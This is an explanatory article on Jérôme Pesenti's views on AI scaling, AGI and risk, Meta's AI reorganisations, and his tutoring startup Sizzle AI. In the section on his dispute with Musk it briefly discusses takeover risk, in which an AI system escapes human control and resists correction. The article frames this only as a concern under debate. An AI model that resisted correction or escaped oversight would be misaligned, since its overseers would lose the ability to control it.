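# Jérôme Pesenti's departure from Meta in 2022 and his later views on AI

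## What Pesenti said about AGI, scaling and risk while at Facebook

Jérôme Pesenti is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who led artificial intelligence at Facebook, now Meta, from January 2018 to June 2022. He left five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then founded Sizzle AI, a tutoring app that runs on large language models. In 2019 and 2020, while at Facebook, he spoke bluntly about his field. He thought the cost of its largest experiments was rising faster than any company could afford, he wanted people to drop the term "artificial general intelligence", and he accused Elon Musk of worrying about the wrong dangers. Most of these remarks are specific enough to compare with later events and with what he has said since.

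Pesenti came to Carnegie Mellon University from France as a postdoctoral mathematician. A colleague, Raul Valdes-Perez, gave him a project on making long lists of search results easier to take in, and according to Carnegie Mellon, Pesenti pushed to turn it into a company. In June 2000 the two founded Vivisimo, whose software grouped web search results into folders by subject. IBM bought the firm in 2012, as APMdigest reported in *IBM Acquires Vivisimo* (2012), and Pesenti went on to lead the team developing question answering, speech and translation software within Watson, IBM's AI business. He then became co-chief executive of BenevolentAI, which uses AI to look for new drugs, as he told the business news site FinSMEs in 2023. During those years he also led an independent review of the British AI industry with the computer scientist Wendy Hall. The review made 18 recommendations, according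 to the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), which Pesenti summarized as better access to data, more people with AI skills and wider use of the technology.

Facebook created a new post for Pesenti, in which he oversaw FAIR, its fundamental AI research laboratory, and the Applied Machine Learning group, which put AI into products such as the News Feed. Quartz's *Yann LeCun is stepping down as Facebook's head of AI research* presented him as the successor to LeCun, the deep learning pioneer who had founded FAIR in 2013. LeCun disputed this, saying in a statement in City A.M.'s *Facebook hires Jerome Pesenti, an expert from UK startup BenevolentAI* that Pesenti was not replacing him as FAIR's director but would oversee FAIR along with the company's other AI groups.

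A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word more likely next time. Lynch, in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, compares the task to autocomplete on a phone. A model trained this way on enough text can also answer questions, write essays and produce computer code.

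Scaling means improving such models by training them with more computation, data and parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many, according to Freethink's *The most impressive language generator yet*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Several laboratories, including OpenAI, had made it their stated goal.

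### The cost of scaling

Pesenti's doubts about scaling were mostly about money. In July 2019, in one of his first public talks since joining Facebook, he said the growing demand for computing power was "keeping me up at night". He added that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on one experiment. VentureBeat (2019) reported that he cited an OpenAI analysis, which found that the computation behind the most advanced systems had grown tenfold each year since 2012. He expected more computation to keep bringing gains, but more slowly, because nobody could sustain that pace. Better software and hardware would have to supply some of the progress. As an example of a cheaper approach, VentureBeat cited Pluribus, a poker program that Facebook and Carnegie Mellon introduced that same day, which was trained using about $150 of cloud computing.

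In a December 2019 interview with Wired, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, Pesenti said the cost of top experiments was going up tenfold each year. An experiment might cost seven figures at that point, he said, but "it's not going to go to nine or 10 figures", because nobody could afford that. He concluded that "at some point we're going to hit the wall", and that in many ways the field already had.

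If costs rise tenfold a year, an experiment that cost $1 million in December 2019, the low end of seven figures, would cost $100 million (nine figures) by the end of 2021 and $1 billion (ten figures) by the end of 2022. One that started at $5 million would pass $100 million sooner, after about 16 months. Cheaper chips would delay these dates only a little. If computation grows tenfold a year while its price halves every two years, cost rises about sevenfold a year, and the $1 million experiment reaches the two thresholds roughly four and six months later, respectively.

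Pesenti made two predictions, one safer than the other. The first, that costs would stop rising tenfold a year, was close to certain, because at that rate a $1 million experiment would cost $100 trillion after eight years, about the annual output of the world economy. The second, that spending would reach a ceiling, does not follow from the first, because slower growth reaches the same sums later. If costs only tripled each year, a $1 million experiment would still pass $100 million in a little over four years. The second prediction was the one that could fail, and training runs costing at least $100 million did follow.

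He hedged the forecast from the start, telling Wired that "not every area has reached the limit of scaling". Becker's Hospital Review summarized his view that the technology was useful and advancing rapidly but that people should not overhype it. He thought the company should respond to rising costs by weighing cost against benefit and getting more out of the computers it had. In the same interview, he said that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, lacked common sense and was closer to pattern matching than to understanding, but he did not say that these flaws would stop scaling.

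Pesenti made the distinction clearer in a mid-2020 public interview with the investor Matt Turck, *Facebook as an AI company*. He said it still surprised him that "scale works" in deep learning, meaning that performance went up when researchers made a system larger. He mentioned BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with more than nine billion parameters, a size that would have been hard to conceive of a few years before. He was still pressing his team to ask "what is the next advance we can get by scaling this up". He said his earlier remark about the wall was "just stating the obvious", that tenfold growth could not last forever.

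That gloss is milder than the original because it keeps the safe prediction about the growth rate and leaves out the ceiling. But Pesenti had not quite abandoned the idea of a ceiling. A few minutes later he said that single training runs costing millions of dollars were not sustainable, "including for companies like Facebook". He also distinguished two costs that people often confuse. Training a model is a large cost that the developer pays once, while running it, or inference, costs little each time but recurs with every use. Inference was still the larger bill at Facebook, where every new post set off hundreds of algorithms.

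He also did not think a slowdown would do much harm. He did not expect an "AI winter", a period when money and interest leave the field. He told Turck that even if all research stopped for ten years, there would still be a great deal to build with existing methods, and he advised founders to work on applications. His own picks for a new company were AI for scientific discovery and AI for creative work, and education was not among them. He doubted that AI would be "accessible to people who don't have a programming background anytime soon", though he was talking about developing and deploying AI systems, not using them.

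### The term AGI

Pesenti objected partly to the term "AGI" and partly to a forecast about it. The two objections are easy to confuse, especially because he tended to state them together.

"I don't believe in AGI," Pesenti told Kahn (2020) in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, a January 2020 Fortune article. "I think it is a bad term." He argued that human intelligence is a poor model for a "general" machine because it is not a single, general-purpose system, and that the term had become associated with the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence passes that of humans. He preferred to set goals for learning, such as software that can transfer a skill between tasks or learn from less data. His position differed somewhat from the founding aim of his own laboratory, FAIR, which LeCun had set up explicitly to create human-like intelligence.

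He explained his argument more fully to Turck, describing his campaign against the term AGI as "a bit of a crusade". He said human intelligence is specific to our world, full of biases and shaped for survival on this planet. People variously use "AGI" to mean a machine that matches human intelligence, one that keeps improving itself, or one that can solve every problem. Achieving the first would not guarantee either of the others, but using one term for all three lets a speaker move from one to another without justifying the step.

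This is a fair complaint about loose talk, but a weaker objection to the idea of AGI itself. Smith (2020), in *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*, describes AGI as the point at which a machine can learn anything a human can. This definition compares machines with people and does not require people to be general in any absolute sense. Pesenti granted that humans tend to have a more general intelligence than computers, which makes generality a matter of degree. Someone who accepted everything he said about the word could still ask when a machine would be able to do most of what people do.

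He answered that with his forecast, telling Turck that "we are nowhere near a human level intelligence" and that it would not come in the next decade, which runs to 2030. The transcript is unclear about the period after that, because he places it in "the next two or three decades" and then immediately says it will take much longer. He also said that nobody, himself included, had a good idea of the date, and that people at Facebook liked to describe the work as "one percent done". Progress in AI could prove this forecast wrong, but it would not settle whether "general" was the right word for even a very capable machine.

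### Takeover risk and the exchange with Musk

The same views reached a much larger audience in May 2020. The news channel CNBC had published a story in which unnamed AI researchers and executives disparaged Musk, who had been warning for years that AI could threaten human civilisation. On 13 May Pesenti responded on Twitter that Musk had "no idea what he is talking about" when it came to AI. He added that "there is no such thing as AGI" and that the field was still far from matching human intelligence. According to Rogers, Musk replied "Facebook sucks" the next day. Holmes notes in *Facebook's head of AI says Elon Musk 'has no idea'* that Pesenti made clear he was not speaking for the company, though Smith reports him adding that LeCun and another Facebook researcher agreed with him.

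In a follow-up tweet, which The Next Web (2020) reproduced, Pesenti wrote that AGI was "a meaningless concept" and that nobody should even talk about it. He said there were many risks related to AI, but that Musk "talks about the wrong ones (machines taking over)", which distracted people from real issues such as fairness. His concern was that takeover risk, the danger that AI systems escape human control and displace or destroy humanity, was drawing attention away from harms already under way.

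Soon afterwards, he described those harms to Turck. He said AI systems should work equally well for people of every skin colour and country. They should be robust, so that a self-driving car does not suddenly leave the road, and transparent enough for people to keep control over them. Software that moderates posts should treat everyone fairly. He also claimed that work on these problems, which does not require imagining computers taking over the world, would end up "protecting us against potential side effects in the far future".

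Much of this depends on how soon human-level AI is expected. If it is several decades away, there is a reasonable case for working first on the systems that already drive cars and moderate posts, and for expecting some of the lessons to carry over. The case is weaker if human-level AI is closer. It also assumes that the two kinds of problem are alike, and Pesenti offered little support for that assumption. A car that leaves the road has failed at its task, whereas people who fear a takeover mostly have in mind a system that pursues some goal very well and resists correction. Methods that prevent the first kind of failure may do nothing to prevent the second.

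### GPT-3

Two months after the argument with Musk, Pesenti gave his most direct assessment of an LLM in those years. GPT-3 was then the largest language model known, and OpenAI had begun to let selected users build programs on it. One of these programs, "thoughts", wrote tweets. Pesenti gave it one-word prompts ("Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust") and posted the results on 18 July 2020. In the tweet, which AIhub reproduced, he called GPT-3 "surprising and creative" but "also unsafe due to harmful biases". He wanted more progress on responsible AI before anyone put text-generating models into production. Synced (2020) interpreted this as suggesting that OpenAI had opened access too early.

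A test with four loaded words shows that a model can readily produce hateful text, but not how often it does. But OpenAI's own researchers had already written that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases", and had found that GPT-3 associated Black people with consistently low sentiment, as Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020) recounts. They had also found the model somewhat less prone to bias than its smaller predecessors, a first hint that scaling might ease the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Pesenti that he shared the concern. He said it was part of the reason OpenAI had started with a closed test, and that the company had added a toxicity filter that was on by default.

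Their disagreement was narrower than it looked, because Facebook had faced the same choice that spring. BlenderBot had learned partly from conversations on Reddit, and Pesenti admitted to Turck that with chatbots of this kind "you cannot really control what they're going to say". Facebook still released it to anyone who wanted it. Pesenti defended the release on the grounds that BlenderBot was for research and not ready for products, and he said he would not advise training a production bot on Reddit. By contrast, outside developers were already using GPT-3 to build applications for the public.

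Pesenti expected self-supervised learning, the technique behind LLMs in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, to take over "in pretty much every area" of AI. He did not regard the method itself as the mistake, and he treated bias as something engineers could measure and train against by changing the objective, the quantity a system is trained to increase. The linguist Emily Bender, by contrast, saw a fundamental problem in training on more text than people can check by hand, as she said in VentureBeat's *The promise and shortcomings of OpenAI's GPT-3* (2020). Pesenti's tweet about GPT-3 was about hateful output, and he did not raise the models' tendency to state false things as fact, which would soon trouble users as well.

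## The 2022 reorganisation of Meta AI and his departure

Pesenti left Meta in June 2022 as part of a plan he had drawn up himself. The plan broke up the central AI organisation he ran and moved many of its staff to Meta's product groups. Andrew Bosworth, who had recently succeeded Mike Schroepfer as chief technology officer, announced the break-up and the departure in *Building with AI across all of Meta*, a post published on 2 June (Meta, 2022).

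### The central organisation and its problem

By then, the organisation had grown almost tenfold from the couple of hundred people it had when Pesenti took over, he said in a podcast interview, IoT For All's *How AI is Transforming Education* (2023). Its applied side worked mainly on moderating content, choosing advertisements and building recommender systems, software that predicts which item a user will respond to and shows it next, as in the Facebook feed. Moderation had been mostly manual when he arrived, but he said AI did about 95 percent of it by the time he left.

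A company that puts its AI specialists in one place can build a tool once and use it in many products, an advantage Bosworth called leverage. The difficulty is getting product teams to adopt it. If a central team trains a better model for recognising objects in photographs, for example, the advertising team still has to connect the model to its own data, make it fast enough to run for every user, check that it improves the advertisements and maintain it for years. The central team cannot do this alone, because it does not control the advertising software and the advertising engineers have their own targets.

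Bosworth credited Pesenti with identifying this problem. Bosworth wrote that the central structure helped in some areas but made it hard to integrate AI into products as deeply as the company hoped. He said centralised approaches reach their limit "when the last mile proves to be too far" for the teams that have to finish the job. He gave no examples or figures, so it is hard to judge how bad the problem was. Pesenti's account of moderation suggests that at least some of the central work reached products on a very large scale.

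Other companies had made similar changes. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Microsoft moved its data and AI units into a business applications group in 2021, and that Google absorbed the health unit of its AI laboratory DeepMind in 2018. It also suggests that a central team helps a company share what it learns and set standards while a technology is new, and that individual business units can manage the technology themselves once it matures. This explanation is plausible for recommender systems and advertising, which Meta had been refining for years, but it fits LLMs less well, because in June 2022 hardly any company had built a mass-market product on one.

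### Where the teams went

The largest change for Meta's existing business was that the AI for Product teams joined the product engineering team. The AI for Product teams worked on protecting users, improving recommendations and supporting advertising and commerce. AI4AR ("AI for augmented reality") joined the XR ("extended reality") team in Reality Labs, Meta's division for virtual and augmented reality. One of AI4AR's projects was Builder Bot, an assistant that creates virtual worlds on request. Both moves put AI engineers closer to the people who would use their work. Bosworth also mentioned a team called AI Platform but did not say where it would go.

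The same reasoning applied less clearly to FAIR, whose work was useful well beyond headsets and glasses. FAIR became part of Reality Labs Research, within the division responsible for the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds on which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had staked the company's future. Bosworth promised that FAIR's mission would not change, and Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and Yann LeCun stayed on as its leaders. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI research becomes part of Metaverse's Reality Labs division*, Meta kept the acronym but changed its meaning from "Facebook AI Research" to "Fundamental AI Research".

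The Responsible AI team, which worked on fairness and related harms of Meta's AI systems, went to Social Impact, a group that builds tools to help nonprofits use the company's platforms. This is the most awkward part of the plan, because Pesenti had told Musk in 2020 that fairness was one of the real issues in AI, yet the team that worked on it moved to a group that did not run the feed or the advertising system. Some distance may help, since people may find it hard to criticise a product if they report to its manager. But they also need access to the product's models and some say over what the company releases, and Bosworth did not explain how the team would get either. The team's position was already delicate. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* cites press reports from 2020 that Facebook's leaders had blocked internal efforts to reduce extreme content because they feared for profits. Joaquin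 Quiñonero Candela, who had led Responsible AI since 2018, left in 2021.

Bosworth let product groups take over the AI teams only if they invested in a "balanced portfolio", which meant supporting existing systems while also advancing the state of the art. Without such a rule, a manager who has to raise advertising revenue this quarter will usually choose a small, reliable improvement to an existing model over a new method that may take two years and then fail. The central organisation had protected some of this longer-term work by keeping it out of the product groups' budgets.

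The condition was weak as Bosworth stated it, because he did not specify how much a group had to spend on new work or what would happen if it spent nothing. He announced a cross-company leadership group under Pineau to evaluate Meta's overall progress in AI. This group could notice that a product team had stopped investing in new work, but Bosworth did not say it could make the team start again.

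### Why Pesenti left

The plan moved Pesenti's teams into the product groups and Reality Labs, which left no central organisation for a vice-president of AI to run. Pineau's group became responsible for following AI across the company. Bosworth wrote that Pesenti had been putting the plan in place over several months and would leave in mid-June, after helping with the early stages. He thanked Pesenti warmly and gave no reason for his departure.

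The announcement came one day after Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer, said she would resign. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* reported that the two events were unrelated and that Pesenti had helped design the new structure. The plan had also been in the making for several months, so it is unlikely to have been a response to her decision.

Pesenti has since told IoT For All that he "decided to leave" to do his own thing again and to work on something beneficial for humanity. This is the most direct evidence about who made the decision, though Pesenti has the most reason to describe it as his own. His account does not establish whether he wanted to go and then designed a structure that could do without him, or concluded that the structure had to change and looked for other work once it left him without a job. Bosworth's post is compatible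 with either.

His reasons for wanting different work are clearer. He told Fore and Suarez (2023), in *Meta's top AI executive left the company for the world of edtech*, that some of his team's work had been very impactful, "especially for the bottom line of the company", but that "the jury's still out" on whether it made people's lives better. In Silicon Republic's *Former Meta VP says AI has 'thrown a wrench' in education* (2024), he asked whether an AI system that developers optimise to keep people "doom scrolling" improves their lives.

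Pesenti complained about the objectives that engineers give systems. A recommender system that learns to maximise engagement will favour whatever keeps people watching or clicking, whether or not they are glad of it afterwards. He said that people pay too little attention to the choice of objective, and that this was one of his reasons for striking out on his own. At Meta he had tried training systems on other objectives, including learning and inspiration, and he claimed some progress. He did not say whether these experiments changed what users saw.

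Pesenti also had a more personal reason. He told Silicon Republic that during the pandemic he became the main tutor to his four children and saw what AI might do for education. Fore and Suarez likewise trace his wish for work with a clearer benefit partly to the pandemic. All these interviews date from late 2023 or early 2024, when he was promoting an education company and had an incentive to present his new job as a natural step from his old one. Still, the accounts agree, and the doubt about engagement reflects poorly on Meta.

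He does not mention a dispute over AI safety or language models in any of them. His worry about engagement concerns an everyday harm from AI, the kind he had told Musk to take seriously, and has little to do with machines escaping human control. He also cannot have left to join the rush that followed ChatGPT, because OpenAI had not yet released it.

### Language models at Meta under Pesenti

Pesenti's summary of his time at Meta can give the wrong impression of his part in the company's LLMs. In the interview with IoT For All, he listed Llama, Meta's best-known family of LLMs, among the things his organisation had done. But Meta released the first version, then written LLaMA, on 24 February 2023 (Axios, *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*, 2023), eight months after he left.

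He may have meant research that began while he was still there, since a large model takes time to prepare and he had overseen FAIR until the reorganisation. He may also have been talking about Meta as a whole. He named PyTorch alongside Llama, although Facebook first released PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, in 2017, the year before he joined. In his next answer he said "we're trying to put this model out there", though he had left Meta 18 months earlier. Either way, Meta released Llama and developed it into a product line after he left.

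Meta did release other LLMs while he was in charge. BlenderBot, the chatbot he had discussed with Turck, came out in 2020. In May 2022, about a month before Bosworth's announcement, Meta released OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. It offered the full model to researchers, not to the public. Silicon Republic lists LLMs "to support AI researchers" and universal speech translation among the company's projects in his time.

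These releases show that Meta built models of GPT-3's size under Pesenti, including in his last weeks, but not that he saw such models as central to the company's AI strategy. He named moderation, advertising and recommendations as the work with the greatest effect on the business. The reorganisation also did not create a dedicated group for turning LLMs into products.

### What became of the structure

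Meta began to reverse the plan within nine months. On 27 February 2023 Zuckerberg announced a product group for generative AI, led by Ahmad Al-Dahle. South China Morning Post's *Meta to form AI product team to keep up with chatbot competition* reported that it would bring together dozens of employees from teams across the company. In November 2023 Meta broke up the Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the generative AI group. Two months later Zuckerberg combined that group with FAIR, saying that the next generation of services required "building full general intelligence". Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, contrasted this with Pesenti's earlier dismissal of AGI as "technobabble" and interpreted it partly as an appeal to researchers whom Meta wanted to hire. Cost probably mattered too. Unlike a system that ranks advertisements for one product,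 a single LLM can serve all of them, so it is wasteful for each product group to train its own.

Meta centralised its AI work further after Llama 4's lukewarm reception in April 2025. That June Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, and told staff in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that it included FAIR and the company's AI product teams. Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in late November 2026, according to *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reported that in October his laboratory released Muse Wonder, its first model that Meta considers to be at the frontier. The gap between research and products that Pesenti had tried to close remained. In 2026 Meta set up another division, Applied AI, to bridge it and reassigned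 roughly 7,000 employees there, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026). By June the unit was in open revolt over the drafting of elite engineers to label data, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026), and Meta's chief technology officer had called the reorganisation "atrocious".

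## Sizzle AI and his case for AI in education

Pesenti started Sizzle AI in March 2023, nine months after leaving Meta and about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He brought from Meta the idea that the methods used to keep people scrolling through a feed could keep them learning instead. Students adopted the app quickly and a college later bought the company, but Sizzle appears never to have published a measurement of how much its users learned.

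### From start-up to college

Pesenti announced in August 2023 that Sizzle had raised $7.5 million in seed funding. Owl Ventures led the round and 8VC took part, according to FinSMEs. Sizzle launched its app the same month, free and with no limit on use. In a description carried by Owl Ventures, the company called its product "direct-to-learner", meaning that it offered the app to students rather than schools. Pesenti explained this choice to Sarlin in the podcast interview *Sizzle AI and the Rise of the AI Study Companion*. He said that the people who buy software for a school district are not the ones who use it, so the company that wins the contract may be the one that sells best, whatever the quality of its technology.

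By late October 2023, Sizzle had more than 75,000 weekly active users and was growing 20 percent a week, Fore and Suarez reported. Sixteen weeks later, Silicon Republic put the number at 100,000, citing Pesenti. At 20 percent a week, it would have reached about 1.4 million by then, but it grew by about a third, or a little under 2 percent a week. Some slowdown was to be expected, because the first figure came when the app was two months old and the school year was starting, and the next sixteen weeks included the winter holidays.

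The last public figure, 1.7 million people in October 2025, is much larger, but it counts everyone who had ever used the app, including those who tried it once (Campus, 2025). Sizzle needed about 15,000 new users a week to reach that total in a little over two years, so its weekly audience may never have risen far above 100,000.

Campus, which bought Sizzle that month, is an online two-year college that had raised more than $100 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. Pesenti became its chief technology officer, and his team took over its engineering. Campus did not disclose the price, according to *MMM Represents Campus in Acquisition of Sizzle AI to Accelerate AI-Powered Learning* (2025), a notice from the college's law firm, Morris, Manning & Martin. Tade Oyerinde, the founder of Campus, said the purchase would speed up its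 engineering plans by two to three years. Buyers usually praise what they have just bought, and 8VC had invested in both companies, so the sale is weak evidence of how well the app taught.

Pesenti had avoided selling to schools, though he had told Sarlin that Sizzle might later make its platform easy for teachers to use. He now worked for a school, Campus, which planned to combine the app with its live online classes and show its teachers how each student was progressing.

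In July 2026, Campus announced that each of its associate degrees, in business, information technology and healthcare administration, would include six applied AI courses in which students work with Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT (Campus, 2026). The college did not mention Sizzle or Pesenti, so it is unclear how much it uses his team's software in its teaching. The app still exists under the college's name.

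### How the products work

A student photographed, typed or uploaded a homework problem, and the 2023 app broke the solution into steps. At each step, it prompted the student for the next move and offered several possible replies. For the equation 3x + 5 = 20, for example, one of the first choices might be to subtract 5 from both sides. The student could ask about any step as often as needed. Sizzle ran the app on several AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

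Ravaglia (2023), in *Interactive AI App Sizzle Guides Student Learning*, explained the appeal of this design by comparing homework with basketball practice. A student who hands in thirty answers and gets them back the next day is like a player who takes thirty shots before learning which ones went in. By then the student has practised the mistake several times. A tutor that responds at each step can catch the error while the student still remembers the reasoning behind it. Students could also work on paper and photograph their intermediate steps with the camera, so they didn't have to learn a special way to type mathematics. At the time, the app covered questions with a definite answer in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and economics.

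Sizzle then added a feed, which Sizzle AI advertised as a stream of "quick, snackable exercises" on a topic the student chose, to scroll through at home or on the way somewhere. In his Ed Post article, *Education Has an Engagement Problem, and AI can Help Fix it*, Pesenti wrote that it could turn any syllabus into practice problems.

By 2025 the feed had grown into a tool for preparing for tests, which Pesenti considered the more valuable product. As he described it to Sarlin, a student uploads the teacher's study guide, and the software identifies the knowledge in it and lists the skills the student needs. When the student chooses a skill, the model generates short exercises, such as fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice questions, for as long as the student wants to continue. The student can skip any exercise, and the app updates its estimate of the student's proficiency in each skill as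 the answers come in. It can also draw up a study plan, for example an hour a day over the four days before the test. A student with no study guide can type in a subject instead. Pesenti's examples were French history in the 16th century and how to become an astronaut.

Students use the solver for homework they want to get out of the way, which makes it tempting to skip the steps. The test-preparation tool is useful only to someone who has decided to study, and copying its answers would achieve nothing. Pesenti admitted that homework help had been fairly easy to offer and that getting people "to really learn" was harder.

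### Learning as the objective

Pesenti's case for AI in education starts from the recommender systems he had worked on at Meta, which pick what to show each user from a large stock of items. He likes to point out that two people who open new TikTok accounts will have entirely different feeds after half an hour. In principle, engineers could replace engagement with learning as the system's objective, and it would then favour whatever exercises taught each student most.

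Until recently, education lacked a stock of items for a recommender to choose from, because in a fixed course everyone reads the same chapter next. Pesenti told FinSMEs that only 3 percent of people who start online courses finish them, which he blamed on curricula that were neither personalised nor engaging. LLMs can write an endless supply of new exercises and adapt them to each student, with football problems for a football fan or explanations in a student's first language. Pesenti told IoT For All that he was not an educator and did not know the best way to teach, so he would give the system many choices and let it learn what worked.

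Learning is much harder to observe than engagement. A video app can detect within seconds that someone has stopped watching, but a student's learning shows only later, when the student has to use it without help, usually where the app cannot record it. Sizzle therefore needed a substitute for learning that it could measure immediately, and a system that optimises such a measure will improve it whether or not students learn.

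In 2023, Pesenti proposed using ICAP, a scale from learning science that ranks what a student does, from most to least effective, as interactive, constructive, active or passive. In his summary, these mean having a discussion, solving a problem, taking notes and just watching, respectively. The app would detect how much effort a student was making and try to move the student up the scale. This is a better target than time spent, since an hour of watching counts for less than an hour of solving problems. But the scale measures activity that tends to go with learning, rather than learning itself, and it fits Sizzle's later exercises only loosely. Picking one of four answers is arguably closer to the active level than to the constructive one, where students produce something of their own.

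Engagement also remained part of the company's work. Pesenti had told Fore and Suarez that Sizzle would measure how much people learned and "not how much they use the app". But when he described the company's weekly experiments to Sarlin, he first said they checked whether people "stay longer", then immediately rephrased this as learning longer and more efficiently. He also planned to add streaks and leaderboards, which reward people for coming back. These efforts can be consistent with the aim of improving learning, since a student who gives up after two minutes learns very little, and a dull app can fail for that reason alone. But data on time spent is always available, and Pesenti knew from Meta how readily a company ends up optimising for it.

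Competition also pushed Sizzle to give students answers. Pesenti said the app had to let them see the solution, because "if we don't show it to you, you'll go somewhere else". It could delay the answer and encourage an attempt first, but students could easily switch to a free chatbot. That makes it harder for a direct-to-learner app to put learning first than for one whose users cannot leave. One satisfied reviewer of Campus, writing when the app was still called Sizzle, noted that a student who does not know the answer "can just tell it to give you the answer".

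Pesenti cited the app's reviews to Sarlin as evidence that it worked. In them, students reported getting better grades with less study time. He said Sizzle hoped to have scientific evidence "at some point", but Campus gave no results on learning when it bought the company a few months later. The sale may make such results possible, since a college has grades and completion rates that a phone app can't collect on its own.

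### Homework, tests and teachers

Pesenti thinks schools have no real choice about AI, because their students already use it. He usually compares it to the calculator, which he says did not make people dumber but freed them from multiplication tables to do more interesting mathematics. He expects something similar for writing. He told IoT For All that asking a chatbot for a whole essay is "a terrible outcome", but that asking it how to improve a sentence, and then trying again, can teach a student to write better. He dislikes assignments that reward length, having watched his own children struggle to fill the page.

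He also thinks that schools that keep AI out will leave their students unprepared for work. In Ed Post's *How AI has become the new Excel for graduating college students*, he argued that employers would soon expect skill with AI, as they already did with spreadsheets, and that schools should teach AI's limits as well as its uses. In 2023, he said that he himself would not hire a developer who did not know how to use GPT-4 or Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

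Pesenti considers homework in its present form close to absurd. Teachers increasingly generate it with AI, students solve it with AI and pretend the work is their own, and teachers then have to mark it. He would prefer that students work at their own pace on an AI platform for a couple of hours, and that the platform report to the teacher what they did and where they stand. This would make cheating on homework pointless if a later test without AI counted for more. The platform would also need to keep a detailed record of how each student works. Pesenti has said that companies like his must be responsible stewards of such data, though according to its App Store listing, Sizzle AI's *Campus* app may link usage data to a person's identity and use identifiers to track people across other companies' apps.

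Pesenti told Sarlin that some tests will always exclude AI, while others will allow it and demand a different kind of performance. He cited the SAT, the American college admission test, for having one mathematics part with a calculator and one without. That example was out of date, because the SAT had dropped the part without a calculator when it went digital, which in the United States happened in 2024. Students can now use a calculator throughout the mathematics section, which makes his "always" look less certain, although a calculator replaces far less of a student's thinking than an LLM does.

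Pesenti does not expect AI to replace teachers. He argues that software can adapt every exercise to each student, which a teacher with 30 students cannot do, and that this would give the teacher more time for discussion and group work. Campus's advising model offers some support for keeping people involved. Every student has a personal adviser, as in a City University of New York programme that Campus credits with doubling graduation rates at two-year colleges. Neither Campus nor Sizzle has offered a comparable result for the app.

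Equal access is the argument he makes most often. He told IoT For All that rich families in New York hire tutors and almost everyone else goes without, so a free AI tutor could narrow the gap. In 2023 he promised a basic version for everybody and a premium one that would not make the free one worse, citing the language app Duolingo as his model. Sizzle was then free to use without limits. It is still free to download, but unlimited courses, unlimited uploads and the most advanced reasoning models now require a subscription, listed at $9.99 or $69.99. The subscription costs much less than a human tutor, but if the more advanced models make fewer mistakes, families who can pay will again get the better tutor.

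### What trials of AI tutors have found

The calculator comparison is partly an empirical claim, and researchers have tested something close to it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. All the students then took an exam on the same material without any help.

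During practice, the plain chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the guided tutor raised them by 127 percent, compared with students who worked without AI. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had worked without AI, while students who had used the guided tutor scored about the same as that group.

These results support Pesenti's main design choice, since a tutor that guided students avoided the harm done by one that gave them answers. They give much less support to the rest of his argument. The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not measurably improve exam scores, so a company that measured learning by practice scores would have been badly misled. Students who used the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, which is a reason to give app reviews less weight. Sizzle's users can also switch to a plain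 chatbot when they tire of hints, which students in the guided group could not do.

Kestin and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They divided 194 physics students at Harvard into two groups. In one week the first group studied a topic at home with an AI tutor while the second covered it in class, and the next week the groups swapped. The classes were built around discussion and problem solving, so the tutor was compared with a good form of teaching, not just a lecture. On tests before and after each lesson, students gained more than twice as much with the tutor, and they typically spent 49 minutes with it, compared with an hour in class.

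The trial covered only two lessons, though, with a test straight after each, and Harvard students are unusually well prepared to study alone. The researchers had also written the tutor's step-by-step solutions in advance, and Bastani and colleagues had given their guided tutor the correct solutions. Sizzle's solver accepted any problem a student photographed, and in late 2023 Pesenti said about 75 percent of its responses were fully accurate. Good results from tutors that were given the solutions may not carry over to a tutor like Sizzle, which had to work them out.

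The wider evidence on AI in education is limited. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. By 2025, Pesenti preferred Sizzle's test-preparation tool to its homework solver. The review gives some support for that preference but does not show that either tool worked.

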